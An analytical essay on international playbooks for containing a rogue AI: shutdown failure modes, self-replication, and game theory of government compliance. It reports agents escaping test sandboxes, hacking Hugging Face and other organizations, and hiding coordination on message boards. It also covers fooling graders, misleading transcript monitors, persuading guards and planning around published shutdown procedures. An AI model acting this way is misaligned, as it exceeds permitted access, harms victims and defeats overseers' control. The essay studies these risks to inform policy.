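Officials would reach the sixth rung only if the others had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways that could happen: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. All four are very unlikely to happen together by chance, but a capable AI could bring them about by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge, so officials shouldn't treat them as independent risks.

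Colgan and colleagues identify five ways the power cut itself could fail, including difficulty physically locating the AI, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so an escaped AI could run at sites that are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those where a company could have built it. If private companies don't cooperate, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and Colgan and colleagues regard disconnection from the grid as "at best a weak backstop".

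Backup power is the least speculative of these problems. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy told data centers on the East Coast to run on their backup generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Data centers also leave the grid without being told to. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes how they dropped 3 gigawatts of demand within seconds from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, and compares this with a case from 2024. Grid operators worry about the sudden loss of demand, but the problem for containment is that many data centers are designed to keep running without grid power, which the sixth rung would cut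 off.

A diesel generator eventually runs out of fuel, but *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) reports that data centers are starting to generate their own power permanently. A utility can't shut down a site by disconnecting it if the site never depended on the grid.

The delay matters only if the AI can still get out of the data center. In the doubling example, two days on backup power with the network connected would allow eight more doublings. If the network were cut, the AI would be confined to the building and would stop running when the fuel ran out. A playbook should therefore put network isolation before any power cut and include authority over both the generators and the grid connection.

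Colgan and colleagues also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would do it. The same criticism applies to pre-authorization. C's consent lets an official sign an order sooner, but the order still has to reach somebody who can find the right building, get into it and switch off the generators. An international playbook would have one advantage over the American arrangements they studied, because it would be meant to cover computers outside US jurisdiction, which they list as a reason a power cut could fail.

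### How many incidents fall in the middle

Colgan and colleagues see a use for cutting the power in what they call a "middle-range scenario", where a moderately dangerous AI is running on identifiable hardware and its developer can't turn it off. They expect that people might quickly disregard legal and organizational obstacles in a civilizational emergency. They also warn that if an AI can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, "pulling the plug is unlikely to work".

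Their example is an agent that a mid-sized firm has adapted for commercial cyber operations and runs in a rented part of a data center. The developer of the underlying model has no control over the agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments that it calls consulting fees. It adapts faster than the defenders, but it still runs in one place. Responding within two days could make a real difference in a case like this.

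If most incidents looked like this, the objection that AI would outrun every procedure would apply only to the rarest and worst ones. There is some reason to think they might. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI*, an online essay, notes that AI agents had become more competent and general but still lagged behind people at long-term planning. A rogue AI like this might be quite dangerous and still have weaknesses that people could exploit. It would also need a lot of computing power, which limits where it can go. The essay accepts, however, that if AI capabilities rose very fast, the first rogue AI to threaten humanity would very likely be the last, with no chance of serious opposition.

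This is a reasonable argument for having a playbook, but it rests on a guess about future AI. Nobody has a count of loss-of-control incidents that could be used to estimate what share would fall in the middle range. That range could also shrink as agents improve and as capable models need less hardware, which would give them more places to hide. A playbook that suits today's agents might be out of date by the time a few governments have ratified it.

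### An AI that waits

Even the agent in the Brown scenario went unnoticed for weeks because it gave the firm falsified logs. A response can't begin until somebody notices a problem, so any time an AI spends hidden must be added to the response time.

*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay from soon after OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, raises this objection to kill switches. An AI so frightening that people want to shut it down might already have hacked the shutdown software or copied itself to an independent server. International procedures are more vulnerable to this problem than a single company's switch, because several governments would want strong evidence before acting, and the strongest evidence is usually that something terrible has already happened.

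An AI can also become dangerous while everyone knows where it is. *Can't we just unplug it?*, another online essay, considers the possibility that an AI's abilities suddenly increase after crossing some threshold and that people don't recognize its power until it is too late. In that case, nobody would see a reason to invoke the playbook. The essay finds no real way to mitigate rapid gains except anticipating them and building cautiously, and says faster ways to shut down servers or data centers "may be a minor palliative".

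Spreading quickly does make an AI harder to hide, because new installations use chips, electricity and money, and somebody may ask where these are going. An AI that wanted to remain unnoticed would probably have to grow slowly, but slow growth may be enough. If installations doubled once a week and nobody noticed for eight weeks, there would be 256 of them when the alarm was raised, as many as after 48 hours of the faster spread. Reducing the response time from three days to six hours would then achieve little. The self-exfiltration window, when Gruetzemacher thinks containment has its best chance, would probably have closed by then.

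Some AI agents have already disguised themselves, though they didn't stay hidden long enough to be beyond control. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board to work together on tasks, and posed as one of its administrators. Moody objects to calling such agents rogue because the word makes software sound human. OpenAI apparently knew about the incident for many months before disclosing it. Governments could shorten such delays by requiring companies to report incidents, without any better technology for detecting AI.

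A more ambitious reply is to look for warning signs before an AI escapes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes doing this with a method that intelligence agencies use to detect and warn of major threats. Its warning signs include scheming, deception and self-preserving behavior. If a model had shown several of these in testing, officials in B and C might need less evidence before acting on a report about it. That would shorten verification, which is likely to be among the slowest steps in a playbook.

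Deception is an unreliable warning sign, however, because people detect less of it as an AI gets better at deceiving them. A clean record might mean that the AI is safe or that it is good at passing tests. Watching for deception should therefore work best on AIs that deceive clumsily. For a more skillful AI, governments would need evidence that doesn't depend on its own account of what it is doing, such as electricity use or network traffic measured by separate equipment.

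### An AI that has read the plan

A playbook would be difficult to keep secret, because ministries, cloud companies and network operators in several countries would need to know what to do, and legislatures might have to approve it. A capable AI could have learned the outline in training or could look it up. It could then avoid the conduct that sets off a response, move to places the playbook doesn't cover, or interfere with the people and systems that have to carry out the response.

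Few critics have developed this argument for an international playbook, but it follows naturally from work on other measures. Colgan and colleagues expect an adversarial AI to try to cause all the failures that would stop people from ordering a shutdown. A published procedure would make this easier by showing which officials have to agree and how much evidence they need.

Knowing the plan can restrict an AI as well as help it. If a playbook treats any unauthorized copying of weights as a trigger, an AI that wants to avoid the trigger has to stay where it is, so the rule helps contain the AI even if no one invokes the playbook. This requires a trigger that covers something the AI needs in order to become dangerous. A trigger based on deaths or economic damage would restrict the AI less, since it could comply while making preparations. And if the AI can conceal the copying, it may respond to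 the rule by concealing it more carefully.

Governments could publish the obligations and keep some operational details secret, such as which warning signs they monitor. With so many people involved, they couldn't rely on that secrecy for long. It is safer to assume, as cryptographers usually do, that an adversary knows how the system works, and to choose measures that would still be effective. Cutting the cable that carries a site's only connection works even if the AI has read about the plan, provided it hasn't already left the site.

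### Limits that bind a superintelligence

Some measures might work against an adversary no matter how intelligent it is. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible because it would still be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Gruetzemacher's safeguards for the "impossible" cases are based on the same idea.

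In the illustration, an AI called AIvan tries to intercept a message between two people, Alice and Bob. AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding stored encryption keys to discovering new physics, and the defenders add a layer of protection each time. They take the keys offline, shield the equipment from radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, every message of the same length fits the intercepted text equally well, so greater intelligence doesn't help AIvan work out which one was sent.

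Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect layers like these to make the AI use more time, computing power or energy and to increase the chance that people detect it, but they don't promise perfect containment. For a playbook, that would mean a longer doubling time and an earlier alarm, the two changes that would help most in the example of A, B and C. The limits on copying are similar. However intelligent an AI is, it can't send a large file faster than its connection allows, although it might find a way to shrink the file or find another connection.

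*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, is skeptical, noting that people have already defeated many of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for example, infected equipment that was not connected to the internet, and an attacker can bypass shielding and encryption by manipulating an insider. The commentary also objects that repeated security reviews could take years, far too long if AI improved quickly, and that an enormous amount of equipment would need protection. It still supports the research, partly because defenses around infrastructure would help against a dangerous AI no matter who built it.

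The commentary's point about manipulation is the stronger one, because a one-time pad can't keep a message secret if the recipient reveals it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that defenders can require several people to approve a sensitive action. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of three guards, and their decisions were independent, it would have a 0.1% chance of persuading all three. A thousand separate attempts would raise its chance of succeeding at least once to about 63%, but nearly all of them would fail, and any guard who became suspicious could report it. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because an argument or a forged order that fools one guard may fool the others.

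Requiring several approvals makes it harder for an AI to persuade people to release it, but it also makes a shutdown easier to block. If three officials must all agree to switch off a data center, and the AI has the same 10% chance of persuading each of them to refuse, it has a 27% chance of stopping the order. An international playbook that needed consent from A, B and C during the incident would have this weakness. Governments could reduce it by letting one official start a short, limited isolation and requiring several to lift it, though this would cause more false alarms.

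## How fast past incidents moved and how fast responders acted

The objection about speed depends on how long responders take compared with how long an incident takes to become uncontainable. The doubling example used invented figures for both. For real incidents, investigators have published when the trouble began and when somebody noticed, which gives some idea of how long responders take. The time an incident takes to become uncontainable is harder to estimate, because no model in the AI incidents below reached a point where its developer could no longer switch it off.

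### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of what followed, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The models worked as agents in test environments that were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see their full abilities. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they guessed it might have the solutions.

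Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers saw the agents' attack on Hugging Face as the first real-world case of loss of control. It is a borderline case. Nobody told the agents to attack, and nobody stopped them for more than eleven days. But they ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time if it had known what was happening.

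OpenAI's technical report gives these dates, with times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| July 13, 00:50 | Agents download Hugging Face source code |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
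| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Nearly twelve days passed between the agents reaching the internet and responders starting to stop them, and about 98% of that time went by before the alert. Even an instant response to the alert would have come six days too late for Hugging Face. The reporting deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act would have made no difference either, because the long delay was in detecting the incident, and OpenAI went public two days after its alert.

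The agents worked quickly once they had a way in. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 on July 11, the busiest day, an average of more than five a minute. The agents had Hugging Face's source code 44 hours after they first obtained internal data. Officials who learned of the intrusion the moment it began but took two days to decide would have been too late to protect the code.

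In the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert and its first attempt to stop the runs, agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own network, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their test environment. One agent finished a challenge from the test at 17:34, three minutes before responders began shutting the test down.

### The signs OpenAI missed

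The delay looks worse because OpenAI had earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported when the technical report came out. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a piece of shared software as a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to the same cybersecurity test and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the shared software.

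OpenAI then treated the matter as a security incident. It took the software offline, revoked credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on July 6. But the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Testing resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuild and had a new message board by that afternoon.

This is a small example of the problem Gruetzemacher raises about lifting containment before neutralization, and the trouble could return without any agent copying itself. Wiping the message board removed the messages, but the research model had trained during the weeks when the board existed and had probably learned to look for one. On July 19, agents running a different model also found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access.

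OpenAI also took a while to be sure it had turned everything off. By July 23, the company had reports that all work involving the research model's family had stopped, and it had locked down the weights. On July 25, it stopped all remaining training and use of the model. On July 29, it found and shut down another version from the same family that had been running with little traffic. OpenAI owned the model, had a strong incentive to find the copies and needed no foreign government's permission. Officials in countries A, B and C would have to take a similar inventory across several companies, some of which would not know what they were hosting.

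### What the victim could see

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Booth notes that the company reported the intrusion to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company's investigators used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, instead of the days it would usually have taken.

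Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own hardware. Safeguards could also block technical teams working under a playbook. Governments could prevent this cheaply by choosing and testing their models beforehand.

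The two companies made the connection partly by luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked for some credentials its agents had taken to be cancelled, and learned that they had already been cancelled because somebody had used them in the attack. Until then, the attacked company couldn't identify its attacker, and OpenAI didn't know what its misbehaving agents had targeted.

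In an international incident, the government of the victim's country might therefore have a police report while the government of the developer's country had heard nothing. A playbook triggered only by the developer's report would have started on July 20 at the earliest, a week after the agents' activity at Hugging Face ended. Letting a victim's report trigger it too would be better, although the victim may not know which model is involved or where it is running.

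### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

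If that had worked in July, somebody would have paused the agents by July 10, more than nine days before responders did. Hugging Face would probably have escaped, but others might not have, because agents had already broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, on July 9.

The claim about the monitoring comes from a test on an incident whose outcome OpenAI already knew, and the company had used findings from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior. They may do less well on unfamiliar behavior. An alert is also useful only if people act on it, and on June 27 the run continued even though the alert worked.

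The 30-minute rule deals with that second weakness by changing the default when responders are unsure from continuing the run, as in June, to pausing it. The same principle would help a playbook, since country C could agree to a short isolation unless its duty officer can show that the alarm is false. But OpenAI loses some research time if it pauses a run by mistake, whereas C might disconnect a hospital. C would probably accept such a rule only for the mildest measures, such as freezing an account.

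OpenAI was also still building tools to let responders halt every test of a given type across the company, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. Without these tools, a developer that has decided to stop its tests may still need hours to find and stop them all.

### Four incidents that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all such tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

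The earliest of these incidents went back to April, so it took about three months to come to light. The search also missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A much larger search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, turned up no others of similar severity. (A separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, involved a model that testers had deliberately connected to the internet, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.)

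Anthropic didn't know about the incidents for months, but its search took only one day, which suggests that the evidence was easy to find for anyone who looked. The two victims that Anthropic could reach by the end of July hadn't noticed either. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on a Friday and notified the organizations on Monday. That delay is reasonable for a break-in that is already over, but in an active incident a weekend could use up most of the available time.

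The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and in the transcripts Anthropic describes in detail, nobody stepped in to end them. Claude Mythos 5's session timed out while it was preparing a second malicious software package. Claude Opus 4.7 lost access to its target. An internal research model identified its target as a real company and stopped by itself, but when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times. The command for doing so failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it, and the model continued until it used up its allotted computation.

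Even a fast defender may have little time to act. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its first package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes, and PyPI's automatic security systems removed it in less than an hour. That was faster than any government could have acted, but by then 15 outside systems had installed the package, and one of them had leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

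Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterward would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's plan, which depends heavily on chains of thought, although OpenAI's monitors also check actions.

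None of these models seems to have been trying to hide from people. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI found that its agents tried to fool the automatic graders, but saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. For a more capable AI that did want to hide, the delays would therefore probably be longer than the eleven days, three months and seven months seen here. But the companies were hardly watching these tests at the time, and they could easily monitor them much better.

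### Whether AI can copy itself and persist

All of these incidents were containable partly because the models stayed on hardware their developers rented or owned. Anthropic says Claude didn't copy itself out in any of its first three cases, and OpenAI ended its incident by stopping the tests. The doubling example, by contrast, requires an AI that can move its weights to other machines, get them running and keep them running.

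Researchers have measured parts of this ability. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two openly available models had produced working copies of themselves, Meta's in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The researchers had told the models to replicate and given them the software to do it, and the copies ran on the same machine. This is much easier than getting established on somebody else's hardware.

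RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covers more of the steps in replication: obtaining money and computing power, getting the weights out, installing them elsewhere and persisting there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of nine. Models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, the institute put the success rate on its replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023, but thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

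These results predate every model in the 2026 incidents, so they are best read as a minimum for what current systems can do. The incidents also give some idea of which obstacles remain. To publish its package, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. It tried several ways of getting money and failed. This identity check delayed it for hundreds of steps, until it found a free email provider that didn't ask for a phone number.

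OpenAI's agents achieved a limited kind of persistence. They kept a foothold on an outside machine for days and used another company's storage as a staging area, while the models kept running at OpenAI. Cutting their connection to the outside machines would have left stolen data and some scripts there, without a model to plan the next step. Playbook drafters most need to know how quickly a 2026 model could set itself up on stolen hardware and how often its copies would survive. Tests in closed environments can't fully answer these questions, and nobody should run the experiment on the real internet.

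### Conficker and the domain registries

Finding a case where responders in many countries worked against an adversary that adapted means going back to an ordinary computer worm. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of domain names and checked them for instructions, so the worm's creators needed to register only one name to take command. The first two versions each generated 250 names a day. Defenders could work out the lists in advance and register or block the names first.

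Microsoft, security researchers, domain registries and ICANN, the organization that coordinates the domain name system, formed the Conficker Working Group and announced it in February 2009. About three weeks later, the worm's creators released a new version. From April 1, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day, 200 times as many as before, across more than a hundred top-level domains, most of them country domains. The group had less than a month to persuade registries around the world to block names in bulk every day, and few of those registries had any duty to help.

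Nearly all of them cooperated. Near-complete coverage was useful because each machine would try only 500 of the 50,000 names per day. If the authors had registered one name, about 1% of the machines would have contacted it that day. Registering one every day for a month would have let them reach about a quarter.

The group's own *Lessons Learned* report (2011) describes keeping the worm's creators from taking control of the infected machines as its greatest success, and failing to clean those machines, millions of which remained infected, as its greatest failure. The success was incomplete because the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In April 2009 the creators used this route to install more software, including a program that sold fake antivirus protection. In the terms used here, the group achieved partial containment and no neutralization.

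Supporters of a playbook can take some encouragement from the fact that registries in about a hundred countries acted together within weeks, without a treaty, on a request that came largely from private experts. But a registry loses almost nothing by blocking a domain name that nobody uses, and C would lose much more by isolating a data center.

The case is less encouraging about a capable AI. Conficker's creators took about three weeks to respond to the group's announcement, while OpenAI's agents got around a rebuilt system in two days, and they weren't reacting to the people who had rebuilt it. Blocking the domain names also worked because infected machines depended on instructions from elsewhere. A rogue AI running on stolen hardware could make its own decisions, so cutting it off from a controller would achieve nothing. The closest equivalent would be cutting off its computing power,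 which has owners in many countries and is much harder to list than the next day's domain names.

### Disconnecting from the fix

The Morris worm shows what can go wrong when responders isolate themselves. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on the evening of November 2, 1988. By a common but rough estimate, it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. It destroyed no files, but it copied itself so often that many machines became too slow to use.

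Programmers at Berkeley had a first set of countermeasures ready within about twelve hours and distributed it over the network, but many sites had already disconnected to protect themselves. Eichin and Rochlis, who helped analyze the worm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) that these sites had hurt both themselves and everybody else. The disconnected sites couldn't get the fixes or report what they had found, and some could no longer pass on other people's email. An early warning from a friend of Morris's, with advice on how to stop the worm, was delayed and reached most of its readers after the crisis was over.

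Under a playbook, C's technicians could face the same choice. If C isolates its data centers, the copies there can't spread, but technicians inside may lose touch with the people in A who know how the agent behaves. Governments can reduce the problem by setting up separate communications and keeping tools and instructions at each site, which is cheap to do beforehand but hard to improvise once the network is down.

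The worm was easy to stop, though, because it couldn't adapt to the countermeasures, so a site that installed them was safe. It also couldn't read the messages in which programmers discussed how to beat it. During the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system. They were looking for test answers and had little reason to follow the defenders' conversations, but an AI trying to survive would have a strong reason to. Sites that stayed connected to coordinate might reveal their plans to such an AI, and it could send them a fake fix.

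## The objection that governments would defect when their own data centers are the target

Even a fast enough containment playbook would work only if governments carried it out. In the example, country C has agreed to isolate its data centers if it receives certain evidence, which A has now sent. C's cabinet could refuse outright, but it would probably find it easier to ask for another day of logs, or to disconnect two of its three server halls and report the job done. All of these would be *defection*, which means failing to carry out an agreed measure, openly or by delay, and a delay can be as bad as a refusal when an AI is copying itself.

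Critics have mostly made this argument about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some of their arguments are weaker when applied to a playbook, because slowing the race would take years of restraint, while a playbook might require only twelve hours of it from C.

### Why C might refuse

A shutdown immediately harms C's patients, its bank customers and a cloud company that employs its voters, while much of the benefit goes to people in other countries. If the shutdown works, C's ministers will have to defend the damage it did without being able to prove what it prevented.

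C may also fear losing ground to its rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. At that rate, C would lose almost no ground in twelve hours offline. But it is hard to prove that an AI has been neutralized, so C might worry that the shutdown would last for months.

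Researchers disagree about how much losing the lead would matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race, assumes that the first state to build an AGI it can control will completely dominate its rival. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would give its owner little power to coerce a country with nuclear weapons. Fearon may well be right, but Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A government that expected the winner to take everything would be reluctant to switch off its own machines even briefly.

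C also has to rely on A's evidence, which could be a pretext for taking a competitor offline. A's technicians can't help search C's data centers without learning C's secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and any inspection intrusive enough to distinguish them would expose algorithms and weaknesses that a rival could exploit. They write about limits on weapons, but foreign technicians searching for a rogue AI would want the same access a spy would.

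The hardest case is an AI that C's own armed forces built. Asking for help would reveal the program, and the officers in charge might believe they could regain control. C could then tell other governments that the system was not rogue, and they would have trouble proving otherwise.

### How much trust compliance requires

A simple model shows how these doubts add up. Suppose containment works only if all *n* states comply. Each state loses *c* by complying and gains *b* if containment succeeds. A state that refuses loses and gains nothing, since its refusal makes containment fail. A state that complies loses *c* either way, but gains *b* only if the other *n* − 1 states also comply.

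If each of the others complies with probability *p*, and their decisions are independent, then all of them comply with probability p^(n−1). A state will therefore comply when

p^(n−1) × b > c, which is the same as p > (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

With the invented values b = 10 and c = 4, the condition becomes much harder to meet as the number of states grows:

| States | Minimum *p* for a state to comply | Chance that all the others comply if *p* is 0.90 |
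|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

For ten states, the exact minimum reliability is slightly above 90%. If ten governments each thought that every other government was 90% reliable, they would all refuse, because a 39% chance of gaining 10 is worth less than the 4 each would lose by cooperating.

Yet every one of them would prefer that all ten complied. Each would then come out 6 ahead, compared with zero if they all refused, and none could do better by refusing alone. A government refuses here only because it expects containment to fail despite its own sacrifice. Game theorists call this an *assurance problem*. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. RAND found in a study of the AGI race that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma, but that restraint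 could also prevail if both judged the risks of racing to be larger than the benefits of being first. A playbook for a prisoner's dilemma needs to penalize defection, while one for an assurance problem mainly needs to give governments good reasons to expect that the others will act.

Doubts about the evidence make the assurance problem worse. If C thinks there is only a 60% chance that A's report is true, the expected benefit of containment falls from 10 to 6. With three states, C would then need to think A and B were each about 82% likely to comply, up from 63%. If C thought the report was less than 40% likely to be true, it would refuse even if it was certain that the others would comply.

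The assumption of independence, though, probably makes large groups look worse than they are. If the other nine governments would all examine the same evidence and reach the same decision, the chance that all nine comply is *p*, and the minimum falls back to 0.40. This is a good argument for a common technical panel, or at least a common standard of proof. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared reference point for escalating incidents that leaves each state free to decide how to respond. That freedom would make the criteria easier to adopt, but other states could know that C will escalate without knowing whether it will disconnect anything.

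Nobody knows what *p* would be in a real incident, though a RAND wargame and the record of the International Health Regulations offer some indirect evidence.

### When not everyone is needed

Containment might still work if one state stayed out, but this can remove the incentive to comply. Suppose nine states out of ten are enough. A state's decision then matters only if exactly eight of the other nine comply. If fewer do, containment fails anyway, and if all nine do, it succeeds without the tenth. The probability of exactly eight is 9 × p^8 × (1 − p), which never rises above 0.39. The expected gain from complying is therefore at most 3.9, just below the 4 a state would lose by complying, so a purely self-interested state refuses no matter how much it trusts the others.

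The assurance problem has become a *free-rider problem*, in which each state hopes to benefit from containment while others carry it out. The playbook could fix this by naming the nine states that must act, which would make each of them indispensable again. The tenth would still be protected without acting, and the states might take a long time to agree on which one that should be.

A real incident would probably involve both problems. C is indispensable if copies are running in its data centers. A state that only has to freeze new cloud accounts, in case the AI arrives, may reasonably think nobody will notice if it doesn't.

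### If other states strike the data center

If C still refuses, A could try to disable the data center on its own, and some legal arguments might support this. *Cyber Warfare* (2019) summarizes rules from the Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under these rules, an injured state may take proportionate countermeasures against the state responsible for a wrongful act, and may defend itself if a cyber operation amounts to an armed attack. But a rogue AI is by definition not acting for C, so A would probably have to argue that C's failure to stop it was the wrongful act.

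Article XII in the full 2025 version of MIRI's draft treaty would authorize members in advance to sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware to stop a state from developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The clause covers forbidden development and deployment, but a playbook could include a similar one for a host government that refuses to act.

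The fullest debate about striking another country's data centers concerns *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. They argue that states will sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence, because it would endanger them whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. The sabotage would start with covert interference in training and end, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centers. If every state expects this, none should try to race ahead. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate devastatingly.

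MAIM is meant to deter governments from building an AI, which is too late once the AI has escaped. But the same threat might deter C from refusing to contain it, so most criticisms of MAIM also apply to a playbook that relies on force.

#### What states can see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't observe each other's AI progress well enough for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to work. They would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centers, but better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its US competitors. A government might therefore miss a real breakthrough, or it might see a rival buy many chips for cloud services, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence,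 and attack. Arnold also expects states to spread disinformation about their progress, and he warns that the spying needed to monitor a rival could help a state steal the rival's technology.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that relying on threats to make a rival open its facilities to inspection is circular. A state would have to threaten an attack over a red line it can't monitor until the threat has succeeded.

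Observation might be easier under a playbook, since the developer or a victim could report the incident. It would still be hard to determine which of C's buildings held the copies, and harder to know whether a strike would destroy them all.

#### Whether a strike would work

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a determined state. Even Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects and never stopped them.

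A partial strike would delay a rogue AI only briefly, because the surviving installations could soon make up the loss, as in the doubling example. By then, C might also have stopped cooperating with anyone.

#### What C would do next

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that the threat of retaliation could deter rivals from striking each other's data centers. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which indicated that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider this before attacking an American data center, and might decide that American dominance was the smaller risk.

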